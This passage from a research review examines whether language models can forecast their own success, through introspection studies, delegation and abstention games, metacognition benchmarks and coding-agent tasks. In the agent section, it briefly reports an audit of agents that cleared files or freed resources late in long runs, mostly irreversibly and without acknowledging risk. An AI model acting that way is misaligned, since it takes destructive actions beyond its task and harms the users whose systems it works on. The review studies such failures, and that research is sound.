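Even a small positive correlation need not reflect knowledge of particular questions. Suppose model A is stronger than model B and predicts success more readily. Both correctly predict that they will solve the easy questions and fail the hard ones. On questions of medium difficulty, only A predicts success and succeeds. The correlation is positive even though both models' predictions depend only on difficulty. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every benchmark except MathBench.

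In this example, A's threshold at least suits its ability, which would be a crude kind of self-knowledge. Pareto AI found little sign of this on SQuAD, where a model's average confidence was not significantly related to its average accuracy.

Moran and Whiting also compared a model's own forecasts with the pooled forecasts of all the models. For each benchmark, they chose a model with typical accuracy and confidence (two models for SQuAD), asked it for a yes-or-no prediction 20 times, and used the share of yes answers as its forecast. The pooled forecast was the share of all models that said yes when each was asked once. The table shows the AUROC of each forecast in predicting the chosen model's results.

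| Benchmark | Model | Its own forecasts | Pooled forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| LegalBench | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| MathBench | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |

The pooled forecast was better than the model's own in six of seven cases and nearly tied with it in the other. On SQuAD questions, for example, polling all the models predicted Claude 3 Haiku's success better than asking Haiku did.

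This comparison favors the pool, though, because averaging many forecasts removes much of their random error. A pool can therefore beat a model that has some real self-knowledge but reports it noisily. The table shows that the shared signal was the better predictor, but it doesn't rule out that a model's own forecast could add information to it.

The models' reasoning also contained information that their forecasts left out. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier on features of the question and of the models' reasoning about their forecasts, such as length and the number of hedging words. It scored 0.79 on LegalBench, 0.70 on MathBench and 0.71 on MMLU-Pro, well above the scores of the models' own forecasts. The classifier had an advantage, since it learned from a record of the models' successes and failures that the models were not given.

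### Solving the problem while forecasting

On MathBench, the pairwise correlation stayed at about the same level even between models of similar accuracy. Moran and Whiting found that this effect came from pairs that combined a model trained to reason at length with one that wasn't. The median correlation in these mixed pairs was 0.129, while pairs of the same type showed no significant correlation. The effect therefore doesn't appear to reflect real self-knowledge.

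On many of the questions behind the high correlations, the reasoning models had solved the problem in the text they wrote before saying yes or no, then reported whether they had succeeded. To count such cases, Moran and Whiting looked for five signs of a solution, including mathematical notation, numbered steps and a length above 120 words, and flagged any response with at least three. They checked samples of this detector's decisions by eye, but had no hand-marked examples to measure its accuracy.

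Moran and Whiting call this a workaround. They want to measure a model's sense of its abilities before it uses them, and a model that has solved the problem no longer needs that sense. They also point out that the correlation vanished when both models in a pair could solve problems this way.

On the other hand, trying something is a normal way to find out whether one can do it. People often judge whether they know a name by trying to recall it. A user who only wants a trustworthy probability has no reason to care how the model arrived at it. The prompt asked the models for a brief explanation but did not forbid them from solving the problem.

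A model can reasonably base its forecast on an attempt at the question if the forecast will be used to decide whether to trust the answer. But if the forecast will be used to decide whether a task is worth starting, an attempt uses up the time and money the forecast was meant to save. An attempt also isn't possible when the task requires hours of work or tools the model lacks while forecasting.

If a model makes a hidden attempt at a question before forecasting, its forecast expresses confidence in work already done, and a benchmark should score it that way. A tester can discourage such attempts by limiting how much text the model may generate before forecasting. The tester can also record how much text the model used and report separate scores for forecasts with and without an attempt.

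### Privileged access and second-order computation

Even a real own-model advantage would leave open how the model produces its forecasts. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense:

- **Privileged access.** The model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone.
- **Second-order computation.** The report must come from a representation of the model's own processing, such as "I produced this answer by guessing", and not just from the processing itself.

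The second condition is much harder to test. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the total strength of a network's internal activity passes a threshold. The rule could be highly accurate without representing the network's activity as its own.

Singh and colleagues used the first condition to re-examine two claims that models can introspect. Ji-An and colleagues had given a model sentences with labels calculated from its own internal activity, then had it predict the labels of new sentences. Many of the sentences described moral or immoral acts, and one set of labels came from a classifier trained to tell these apart. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before training the classifier, so that its output no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the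 more common label. For another set of labels, simple classifiers given only the input words did at least as well as the model.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked models to predict how strongly they favoured a remembered fact over a false claim in the prompt, such as Paris over Rome as the capital of France. The models chose the correct level, out of three, 42% to 54% of the time. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers that saw only two names from each question, such as "France" and "Rome", and chose correctly 48% to 57% of the time. The models may therefore have been responding to something as simple as how common the names are.

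A third re-test concerned an experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, described in Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). Lindsey injected "thoughts" into models' neural networks, and the models could at least sometimes detect and describe them. This design meets the first condition, since the injection does not appear in the text. But a model could also succeed by noticing that something was unusual.

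To separate these explanations, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they did not alter the network but filled the prompt with instructions to obsess over a word. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could distinguish injections from normal trials, but they often reported the strange prompts as injections too. Even when given "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, the models could not reliably tell the two apart. The researchers had no access to the Claude model that Lindsey tested, so this does not show that Claude would fail.

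Locating an injection may also require little introspection. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's processing of one sentence out of nine and asked the model which one it was. The fully pretrained OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6% of the time, where guessing would give 11.1%. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activity was right 99.1% of the time, and it still beat guessing, at 37.2%, on a version of the model with random, untrained parameters. An injection leaves an obvious trace, so detecting one is weak evidence that a model can detect subtler things, such as whether it remembers a fact.

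None of these experiments had models forecast their own success, but they show that a label about a model's inner state can easily be predictable from the question. A metacognition benchmark can test the first condition with the other-model baseline, but it cannot test the second by scoring forecasts.

### Evidence that models can predict themselves

The main opposing evidence comes from *Looking Inward*, in which Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own short answers. For example, a model might see the start of a number sequence and predict whether the next number it would give is even, or see part of a sentence and predict the second letter of the continuation it would write. The models had to make these predictions without writing out any reasoning.

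Binder and colleagues then trained a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour and tested both on new kinds of question. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. The average of the two gaps, using the formula above, is an own-model advantage of about 15 percentage points. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap.

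A further experiment changed GPT-4o's behaviour through additional training that included no questions about the model itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

These results are good evidence that privileged access is possible. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model silently works out what it would say and then reads off the property. Singh and colleagues accept that this would meet their first condition, but not the second, because the model would be using its ordinary processing and not a representation of it. Silent simulation is also hard to separate from the problem-solving that Moran and Whiting exclude. The main difference is that the simulation happens inside the network and the problem-solving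 happens in written text.

A model can predict its own answer without knowing whether that answer is right. If a model always says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, it can simulate its answer and predict that the first letter will be S, but the simulation won't show that the answer is wrong. Simulation could still help when a model is uncertain between several answers, because uncertainty is often a sign of error. In line with this, *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) found that trained forecasts on unfamiliar subjects followed the consistency of a model's answers more closely than their accuracy.

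The advantage also had limits. Before training, the models predicted themselves about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Even after training, they failed to predict properties of longer responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Llama had no advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer when a user questioned it (74.5%, against 76.5% for GPT-4o). In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained models on a wider range of questions about themselves. The models improved but showed no consistent advantage in predicting themselves.

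*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises another objection, that differences between two models could produce an apparent advantage without any introspection. Its tests used no extra training and accounted for how similar the models were. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgements about language matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models'. The survey calls the overall evidence on privileged access mixed.

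Kadavath and colleagues took two models with different training data and taught each to forecast whether it knew the answer to a trivia question. Each model gave noticeably higher forecasts to questions that only it got right than to questions that only the other got right. A signal shared by both models, such as question difficulty, could not explain this difference on its own.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for the same kind of information inside newer models. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the internal activity of either that model or another one as it read the question. On full question sets, the model's own activity usually gave no advantage. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 75% to 80% of questions, and this overlap could hide an advantage.

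Ashuach and colleagues scored the same probes only on questions where the models' results differed. A model's own activity then predicted its correctness better than another model's activity did, on all three sets of factual questions and for all three main models. The gain was small, typically a few hundredths of AUROC, and did not appear in mathematics. A plausible reason is that models remember different facts, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem itself.

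### How far the sceptical results reach

Moran and Whiting studied only what models report and did not probe their internals, and their method could miss weak self-knowledge. A model that gives itself a 60% chance of solving one question and a 95% chance of solving another may say yes to both, so the data would not show the difference. They asked for each judgement only once in the pairwise test. Some SQuAD questions may also make little sense without their passages, which would add failures that no model could foresee.

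The models are also no longer current. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) included newer ones, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and asked them to predict rates instead of answering yes or no. Across nine tests of behaviour and ability, the models predicted how their results would vary between situations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure in different subjects.

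When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test questions, the average correlation between the models' predictions and their own behaviour was 0.24. When they asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general", it was 0.28. Using the average of other models' predictions about themselves raised it to 0.35. Pooling predictions gives that average an advantage, but a comparison without pooling had a similar result: each model's predictions fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour. The newest models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying what was particular to themselves.

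For ability, however, there was almost nothing particular to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's results the other models' results left unexplained:

Model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between a model's results and the average of the other models' results, and c is the highest correlation that a perfect forecaster could reach given the noise in the data. The share was about 4% on the ability test, because the models found the same subjects hard, and as high as 97% on some tests of how agents follow policies. A model that shows no self-knowledge on the ability test may therefore have had no chance to show any. Single questions give a model more chance to show self-knowledge than whole subjects do, since the models that Ashuach and colleagues tested differed on about one question in four or five.

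### What a benchmark needs to support a claim of self-knowledge

To measure self-knowledge, a benchmark needs questions on which models of similar ability get different results. Questions about obscure facts are more promising than mathematics problems. As the previous section explains, the tester should choose the questions using one set of runs and score the forecasts against another. The tester should also report the model-specific share to show how much self-knowledge the test could detect.

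Each model should then estimate the probability that it will answer each question correctly, and the tester should compare this estimate with the model's expected accuracy over repeated attempts. Scoring every model's forecasts against every model's results gives the own-model advantage for each pair. As an additional check that takes little extra work, the tester can also ask each model how likely AI models in general are to answer correctly, as Blandfort and Pawar did.

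The tester should also measure what a model's own forecast adds to the shared signal. One way is to fit this formula on some questions and test it on others:

Log-odds of success = a + b × (other models' pooled forecast) + c × (model's own forecast)

The constant a accounts for the model's overall ability. If c is zero, the model's own forecast adds nothing to the pool. A positive c is not enough to show self-knowledge, because any extra forecaster can help average out the pool's errors. The tester should repeat the calculation, replacing the model's own forecast with one from another single model that is left out of the pool. If the model's own forecast improves the predictions more, across many models and in both directions, that is evidence of self-knowledge and not just of an ability to recognize hard questions.

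## Tests that infer self-knowledge from choices

A tester can look for self-knowledge without asking a model for a probability. For example, the tester can let the model either answer each question or hand it to a teammate, then check whether it hands over the questions it would get wrong. This method resembles the opt-out tests that psychologists use with animals and young children.

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, argues for inferring self-knowledge from a model's choices rather than its stated confidence. Language models learn from much of what people have written, including people's descriptions of their own thoughts, so a model can produce a convincing self-report by imitation. Imitation helps less in an unfamiliar game, and choices also show whether a model acts on what it knows.

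A choice carries less information than a probability and also depends on how much risk the model accepts. To judge whether a choice was sensible, the tester has to work out when each option has the higher expected score.

### When a bet is worth taking

Suppose a right answer earns G points, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining earns nothing. If the model's chance of being right is p, it should answer when its expected gain is larger than its expected loss:

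p × G > (1 − p) × L

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > L / (G + L)

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, the threshold is the 75% used earlier. Raising the loss to ten points raises the threshold to 91%, and a loss of 100 points raises it to 99%. A tester can also choose the threshold first and set the points to match. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − τ points for a right answer and takes away τ for a wrong one, so a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above τ. For a threshold of 85%, a right answer earns 0.15 points and a wrong one loses 0.85.

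If abstaining earns S points, the threshold becomes (S + L) / (G + L). The same reasoning applies to work contracts that penalize failure and to decisions to stop work in Meta-HCH-Bench.

Letting the model choose the size of its bet adds little information about its confidence if it maximises its expected score. Suppose it can stake one to ten points, which it gains if right and loses if wrong. If its chance of being right is p, the expected gain from a stake of w is (2p − 1)w, so the best stake is ten points when p is above 50% and one point when p is below 50%. The model would therefore stake the same amount at 55% as at 95%.

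### How a biased threshold hides good monitoring

A model can have an accurate sense of which of its answers are wrong and still make choices that suggest it doesn't. Suppose it answers 85% of questions correctly, and its internal confidence follows one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong ones, with centres 1.5 standard deviations apart. Its confidence then has an AUROC of 0.86.

If the model withdraws every answer with confidence below the midpoint between the curves, it withdraws 77% of its wrong answers and 23% of its right ones. With a cutoff two standard deviations lower, it withdraws only 11% of its wrong answers and 0.3% of its right ones. Its monitoring is exactly as good as before, but the gap between the two rates falls from 55 percentage points to 10, and the model keeps 98% of its answers. The correlation between withdrawing an answer and being wrong falls less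 sharply, from 0.42 to 0.27.

Answering nearly every question can also be the right policy. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, a model whose chances of being right range from 55% to 99% should answer every question. Its choices would then not show how well it can tell the 55% questions from the 99% ones.

### The Delegate Game

In work presented at ICLR 2026, Ackerman tested 17 models released between February 2024 and August 2025. In the Delegate Game, a model is paired with a simulated teammate and tries to maximise their combined number of correct answers. It first sees 50 earlier questions with feedback on the teammate's answers, so it can estimate the teammate's accuracy. It then chooses whether to answer each new question or delegate it. If the teammate is right 60% of the time, the model should answer only when its own chance of being right is above 60%.

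Ackerman took the questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, and from SimpleQA, and used both sets in multiple-choice and short-answer form. Each model answered all the questions before the game, which provided a baseline of which ones it got right.

To control for how hard a question looks, Ackerman calculated partial correlations between a model's choices and its baseline results, which remove the effect of other variables. These variables included the subject, the type of answer, the length of the question and, for GPQA, how hard people had rated it. For models whose output probabilities were available, Ackerman also included the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

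Many models still showed a statistically significant correlation, but the highest across all models and question sets was 0.3, and few models had a significant correlation on all four sets. Newer models generally did better, with a significant trend on every set except the multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. Ackerman ordered the models roughly by overall capability, so this trend does not separate the effects of release date and ability.

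A correlation of 0.3 is stronger than it seems, because the probabilities that models gave their baseline answers only weakly predicted whether those answers were right, with AUROCs of 0.5 to 0.75. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and its confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. A yes-or-no choice based on a signal with an AUROC of 0.75 would then correlate with correctness at about 0.37 at most. Models also changed their answers on nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer in the game, so the baseline was an imperfect measure of which questions they would get right.

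Ackerman therefore also compared the choices with each model's baseline uncertainty, measured by how widely the model spread its probabilities across the answer options. After the same controls, the highest correlation was nearly 0.5. This shows that some models acted on a signal related to their own uncertainty, whether or not that uncertainty predicted their mistakes well.

Outward signs of difficulty often influenced the choices as much as this signal did, and sometimes misled the models. Several models delegated more of the factual questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at them. The controls leave out other models' results on each question, so part of the remaining correlation may reflect a difficulty signal shared across models.

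In most of Ackerman's comparisons, a model's decisions to delegate followed its baseline uncertainty more closely than its stated confidence did, and depended less on the question's apparent difficulty. In a simpler game without a teammate, a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost one. Choices in that game were more strongly related to apparent difficulty than choices in the Delegate Game were.

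Bias towards one option also affected the results. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the project, reports that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too rarely. The pattern was similar without a teammate, so misjudging the teammate was probably not the cause. On short-answer SimpleQA questions, only two of 11 models improved their accuracy by more than chance, but most models' choices correlated significantly with their baseline results. In the later paper, GPT-5 had the strongest bias towards answering, which may explain its weak score.

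Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used its self-knowledge to raise the team's accuracy above what either member would have achieved alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In most other cases, the team would have done substantially better if its stronger member had answered every question.

### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's second game tests whether a model can anticipate what it would say. The model sees a question from the baseline test, is told that its previous answer was wrong, and must give a different one without seeing the first. To avoid repeating itself, it has to work out which answer it would normally give.

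Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt has changed. Ackerman measured this with a neutral version in which the earlier response "was lost in transmission", then calculated:

Score = (change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game, its score is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. Many models scored above zero, and newer and larger ones tended to do better. But even the best changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

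A model could also change its answers without anticipating what they would have been, by picking an option at random, choosing an implausible one or making its choices noisier. Ackerman looked for signs of these strategies in the multiple-choice results. A model that anticipates its first choice should often switch to the option that was its second choice in the baseline, without becoming more uncertain overall. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed every check on both question sets.

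GPT-4.1 was among the models that delegated too rarely in the other game, and the two games ranked models differently overall. Like Binder and colleagues' experiments, the Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answers rather than its failures.

### The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested 20 models on 524 items covering learning, metacognition, social reasoning, attention, executive functions and decisions about seeking help. After answering an item from the first five groups, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer and whether to bet that it was correct. The main score is the difference between two withdrawal rates:

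Withdraw delta = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average withdraw delta, at 39 percentage points, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 at 32 and GPT-5.4 at 28. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored −1 because it kept about 97% of its answers whether or not they were right. Cacioli describes this pattern as "consistent with monitoring without control", but it is equally consistent with no monitoring. The prompts attached no points to keeping or withdrawing an answer, so they gave the models no threshold for deciding when to withdraw. As in the earlier example, a low withdraw delta could come from a poor signal or a reluctance to withdraw.

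Cacioli reports a correlation of 0.16 between accuracy and the withdraw delta, which means the two were nearly unrelated. The paper therefore overstates the result when it describes the accuracy and self-monitoring rankings as largely inverted. It supports that description by citing Cacioli's similar result for four open models, but Cacioli later withdrew that result.

One of the battery's most striking results is also doubtful. DeepSeek R1 appeared to withdraw 91% to 99% of its answers in four of the groups, despite getting every item in them right. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), a follow-up by Cacioli, retracts an earlier description of R1's self-monitoring because of a scoring error in the analysis of the battery. The corrected analysis also treats some cases of apparent blanket confidence as uncertain. For example, Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking kept 96% of its wrong answers, but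 it had only 27.

The final 72 items tested decisions the model made before answering. It could answer directly for full credit if right, ask for a hint and earn half credit, or decline and earn a quarter. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered 98.6% of these items directly, and Cacioli concludes that they monitor themselves without regulating what they do. However, answering directly earns more on average than declining when the chance of success is above 25%, and more than taking a hint that guarantees the right answer when it is above 50%. Since Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit and GPT-5.4 earned 84%, answering nearly everything directly may have been close to the best strategy.

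Haiku 4.5 requested hints on 14% of the items. Across the 20 models, the correlation between the withdraw delta and the share of direct answers was 0.17 (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.57). The battery therefore cannot show whether models that judge their answers well also make good decisions before answering.

A model's responses to different questions about its own knowledge can be inconsistent. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) checks the battery for contradictions, such as withdrawing an answer but betting that it is correct, and finds that questions asked before and after answering gave inconsistent results for 12 of the 20 models. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* finds zero rank correlation between AUROCs from the battery's choices and AUROCs from the same models' stated confidence on MMLU. The two tests differ in their items as well as their method, but the result suggests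 that a score from one kind of test should not be treated as a model's general level of self-knowledge.

### MIRROR

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) reports a larger set of tests, with about 250,000 evaluations of 16 models. Each combination of model, question, format and condition counts as one evaluation. The benchmark contains 5,000 questions in eight subjects, and 597 tasks that each combine two subjects.

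Wang gave models the same questions in five formats:

- **Betting.** The model answered and staked one to ten points, which it gained or lost.
- **Opting out.** A right answer earned three points, a wrong one lost one, and skipping earned one. The threshold for answering is therefore 50%.
- **Choosing a task.** The model picked a hard question, for a gain of five points or a loss of three, or an easy one, for a gain of one or nothing.
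- **Using tools.** The model could use a calculator, search the web, ask an expert or flag the question for review.
- **Answering freely.** Wang counted expressions of doubt and measured the length of the response.

One experiment tested whether models could predict their success on tasks that combine two subjects. If a model is right 70% of the time in each subject, and its successes in the two are independent, it gets both parts right only 49% of the time. On 112 such tasks, every model's average confidence was above 73% and its accuracy was below 54%. Wang measures how much the error of these forecasts exceeds the error in a single subject, and this excess ranged from 0.434 to 0.758. In an earlier version with about 25 tasks, it ranged from 0.500 to 0.943. Both versions use absolute differences, which do not reward honest forecasts, as an earlier section explains, so the gap between average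 confidence and accuracy is clearer evidence of overconfidence.

The experiment on action used two-part tasks and identified each model's weak subjects from its earlier results. The confident failure rate is the share of parts in those subjects that the model attempted on its own and got wrong. Wang measured it under four conditions:

| What the model received | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
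| The task alone | 0.600 |
| The task and the model's earlier scores | 0.605 |
| The task, the scores and instructions for using them | 0.514 |
| An outside rule that decided whether the model should act | 0.143 |

Showing the models their scores made no significant difference. This is good evidence of a control problem, because the models had the relevant information and did not act on it. The instructions helped somewhat, and the outside rule helped most.

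A part that the rule hands to another person or tool never counts as a confident failure, even if that person or tool also gets it wrong. Handing over a random 76% of the parts in weak subjects would therefore produce the same fall from 0.600 to 0.143. The rule also relied on the tester's record of each model's accuracy, so its success shows the value of that record, not of the model's self-knowledge.

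The share of work completed correctly is more informative. The outside rule raised overall success from 37% to 47% when the help was right about half the time, as it was in a separate set of cases Wang collected, and to 62% when the help was right 80% of the time. The model would have correctly completed about 39% of the parts that the rule handed over.

How much the confident failure rate fell also depends on how Wang handles the data. It fell by 76% in the main result, but by between 53% and 61% under three other definitions of a weak subject. About 28% of the data on task parts were missing because requests to the models failed. In the check on missing data, counting those as wrong answers reduced the fall from 73% to 56%.

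Wang's evidence that the models knew their limits is weaker than the evidence about their actions. The main measure, the MIRROR gap, is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when betting and its accuracy when answering freely, and it does not use the size of the bets. An absolute difference can never be negative, and a model could be more accurate in one format for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge, so the positive gap in every model is weak evidence of the overconfidence Wang infers from it.

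### Whether good monitors also act well

A tester needs to measure monitoring and control separately. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three. A model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 60% chance on each of another 50. It would average 30 points by answering only the first 50, but it answers all 100, which averages zero. If it stated its chances correctly as 90% and 60%, the problem is control, because it should have skipped every question below 75%. If it stated 95% and 80%, the problem is monitoring, because answering every question was the right choice given those forecasts.

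*MetaLoop* (Petrova, Burden and Wynne) tested monitoring, action and learning from feedback with seven tasks, which were given to 12 models and 460 people. Most models produced usable confidence estimates but did not act on them appropriately. Only one model combined good calibration with rational betting, and accuracy did not predict metacognitive ability. People also failed to act on what they knew, but they were loss-averse, while the models were overconfident. Someone who feels a loss twice as strongly as a gain would want a 67% chance of winning before accepting an even-money bet, although 50% is enough to break even.

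MetaLoop addresses the gap between monitoring and control more directly than the other three projects. But Petrova and colleagues have published only an abstract and a short summary, without the scores needed to judge the size of the gap. Ackerman, Cacioli and Wang each published alone, and their tests do not yet have enough independent replications to make the findings secure.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) helps separate the two problems. The researchers varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points, with one point for a right answer and none for abstaining. The models kept answering nearly every question, even when abstaining on many of them would have scored better. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

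The researchers then replaced the models' choices with those the rational rule would give for their stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test, this improved all ten models' scores at penalties of ten points or more. After scaling for the size of the penalty, GPT-5 nano's score rose from −0.688 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.517 to −0.169. A large part of the problem was therefore that the models did not act rationally on their stated confidence. But all ten would still have done better by abstaining from every question, which would have scored zero. For Gemini, at least a third of the shortfall came from overconfident estimates.

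There is also evidence that models can act on their confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured four models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then gave them the same questions with an option to abstain. The models tended to abstain when their earlier confidence was low, and confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty or subject matter did. In one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, the researchers altered the internal activity associated with confidence. Raising it reduced abstention and lowering it increased abstention, which shows that this activity affected the choice.

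Kumaran and colleagues excluded a fifth model because it abstained only 4% of the time, so their results cover only models that abstained more often. They also found that models could follow an explicit instruction to abstain below a given confidence level. The models that ignored rising penalties had to work out that level themselves. One possible explanation is that models can compare their confidence with a threshold but are bad at working out the threshold from the penalties. The studies used different models and questions, so a direct test would have to give the same models both kinds of instruction on the same questions.

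*Act or Escalate?* (2026) fits this explanation. Describing the consequences of a mistake did not by itself improve models' decisions about when to ask for help, but it did help reasoning models when they also had more time to think. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) suggests another cause. In ten models, the parts of the network that favour answering acted in earlier layers than the parts that favour abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the decision.

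Models can also be poor at monitoring their errors but still able to correct them. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters did not lower their stated confidence when their reasoning contained an error, but they could correct their reasoning after the researchers inserted words expressing doubt.

A model that is good at completing tasks is not always good at declining the ones it should. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on pairs of similar tasks, one to complete and one to decline. On average, the models were correct 21 percentage points more often on the tasks to complete than on the tasks to decline. Gemini 3 Flash scored 92% on the tasks to complete and 44% on the tasks to decline. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at declining (79% against 77%).

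A gap between judgement and action can also appear in tests that do not involve predicting success. In *MEDLEY-BENCH*, Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues (2026) gave 35 models 130 problems in areas such as medical diagnosis and code review. Each model analysed a problem, revised its analysis alone, then revised it again after seeing the views of eight other models. Larger models were generally better at evaluating reasoning but not consistently better at controlling their own revisions. The benchmark measures how well a model updates its beliefs under social pressure. One hundred of the problems had no single right answer to compare with the model's confidence, and Abtahi and colleagues say that the benchmark does not measure metacognitive accuracy in that sense.

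To find out whether a model acts on its self-knowledge, a tester can collect its forecasts in one session and its choices in another, using the same questions and several different penalties. The tester then applies the rational rule to the forecasts to find what the model should have chosen if it believed them. The difference between the score for those choices and the model's actual score is the number of points it lost through poor control. Correcting the forecasts using results from other questions and applying the rule again shows how many more points the model could have scored with better calibration. The penalties should produce thresholds throughout the range of the model's chances of being correct, because a penalty under which the model should answer every question cannot reveal either problem.

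## Forecasting success on coding and agent tasks

A failed attempt at a long task can waste hours of computing time, while a wrong answer to a trivia question wastes a few seconds. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, and it processes most of its earlier work again at every step. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process) as a typical conversation about code. Users pay for these tokens even if the agent fails. Failures also tend to cost more. GPT-5 used slightly more tokens per task on the 100 tasks that all eight tested models failed than on the 230 that all eight solved, and Kimi K2 used about two million more.

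Even the strongest agents often fail. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of engineering work in unfamiliar software, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%.

Agents can also do damage while working on a task. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes an audit that flagged 65 unsafe actions, many of them late in long runs, when agents cleared files or freed resources to keep going. Three-quarters of the actions were irreversible, and the agents acknowledged no risk in 97% of them. Some runs that solve the task also do harm, so a forecast of success doesn't rule out harm.

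Suppose a success is worth V, an attempt costs c whether or not it works, and a failure does further damage h. The betting rule from the previous section then says to attempt the task if

p > (c + h) / (V + h)

If a success is worth $10, an attempt costs $5 and a failure does no damage, attempting a task makes money on average only when the chance of success is above 50%. An agent that succeeds on a quarter of tasks would lose $250 by attempting 100 of them, but it would earn $125 if it could predict its 25 successes and attempt only those. If each failure also did $10 of damage, the threshold would rise to 75%.

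### Forecasts on single coding problems

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models can predict their own success on tasks. The first experiment used 1,140 Python problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark. The researchers showed Llama, GPT and Claude models each problem, told them not to solve it, and asked for the percentage chance that they would solve it in a single attempt. The instructions warned that failing later would be "a very costly mistake". The models then attempted each problem in response to a separate prompt.

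Every model overestimated its success rate, despite the warning. Most still did better than chance at ranking the problems they would solve above those they would fail. Most of the Claude models were worse at this than several of the Llama and GPT models.

Barkan and colleagues switched off reasoning in the models that had it, to stop them from solving the problem before forecasting. The results therefore don't show how well these models forecast when they can reason first, as they usually can in practice. The experiment also didn't compare each model's forecasts about itself with another model's forecasts about it, so the forecasts may reflect only which problems are hard for models in general.

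### Nine work contracts

In the second experiment, each model played a software contractor and received nine offers in a row. Each contract was a BigCodeBench problem that paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. The model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether it had succeeded, but it got no feedback on contracts it declined. Earlier contracts stayed in the conversation, and the model had instructions to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

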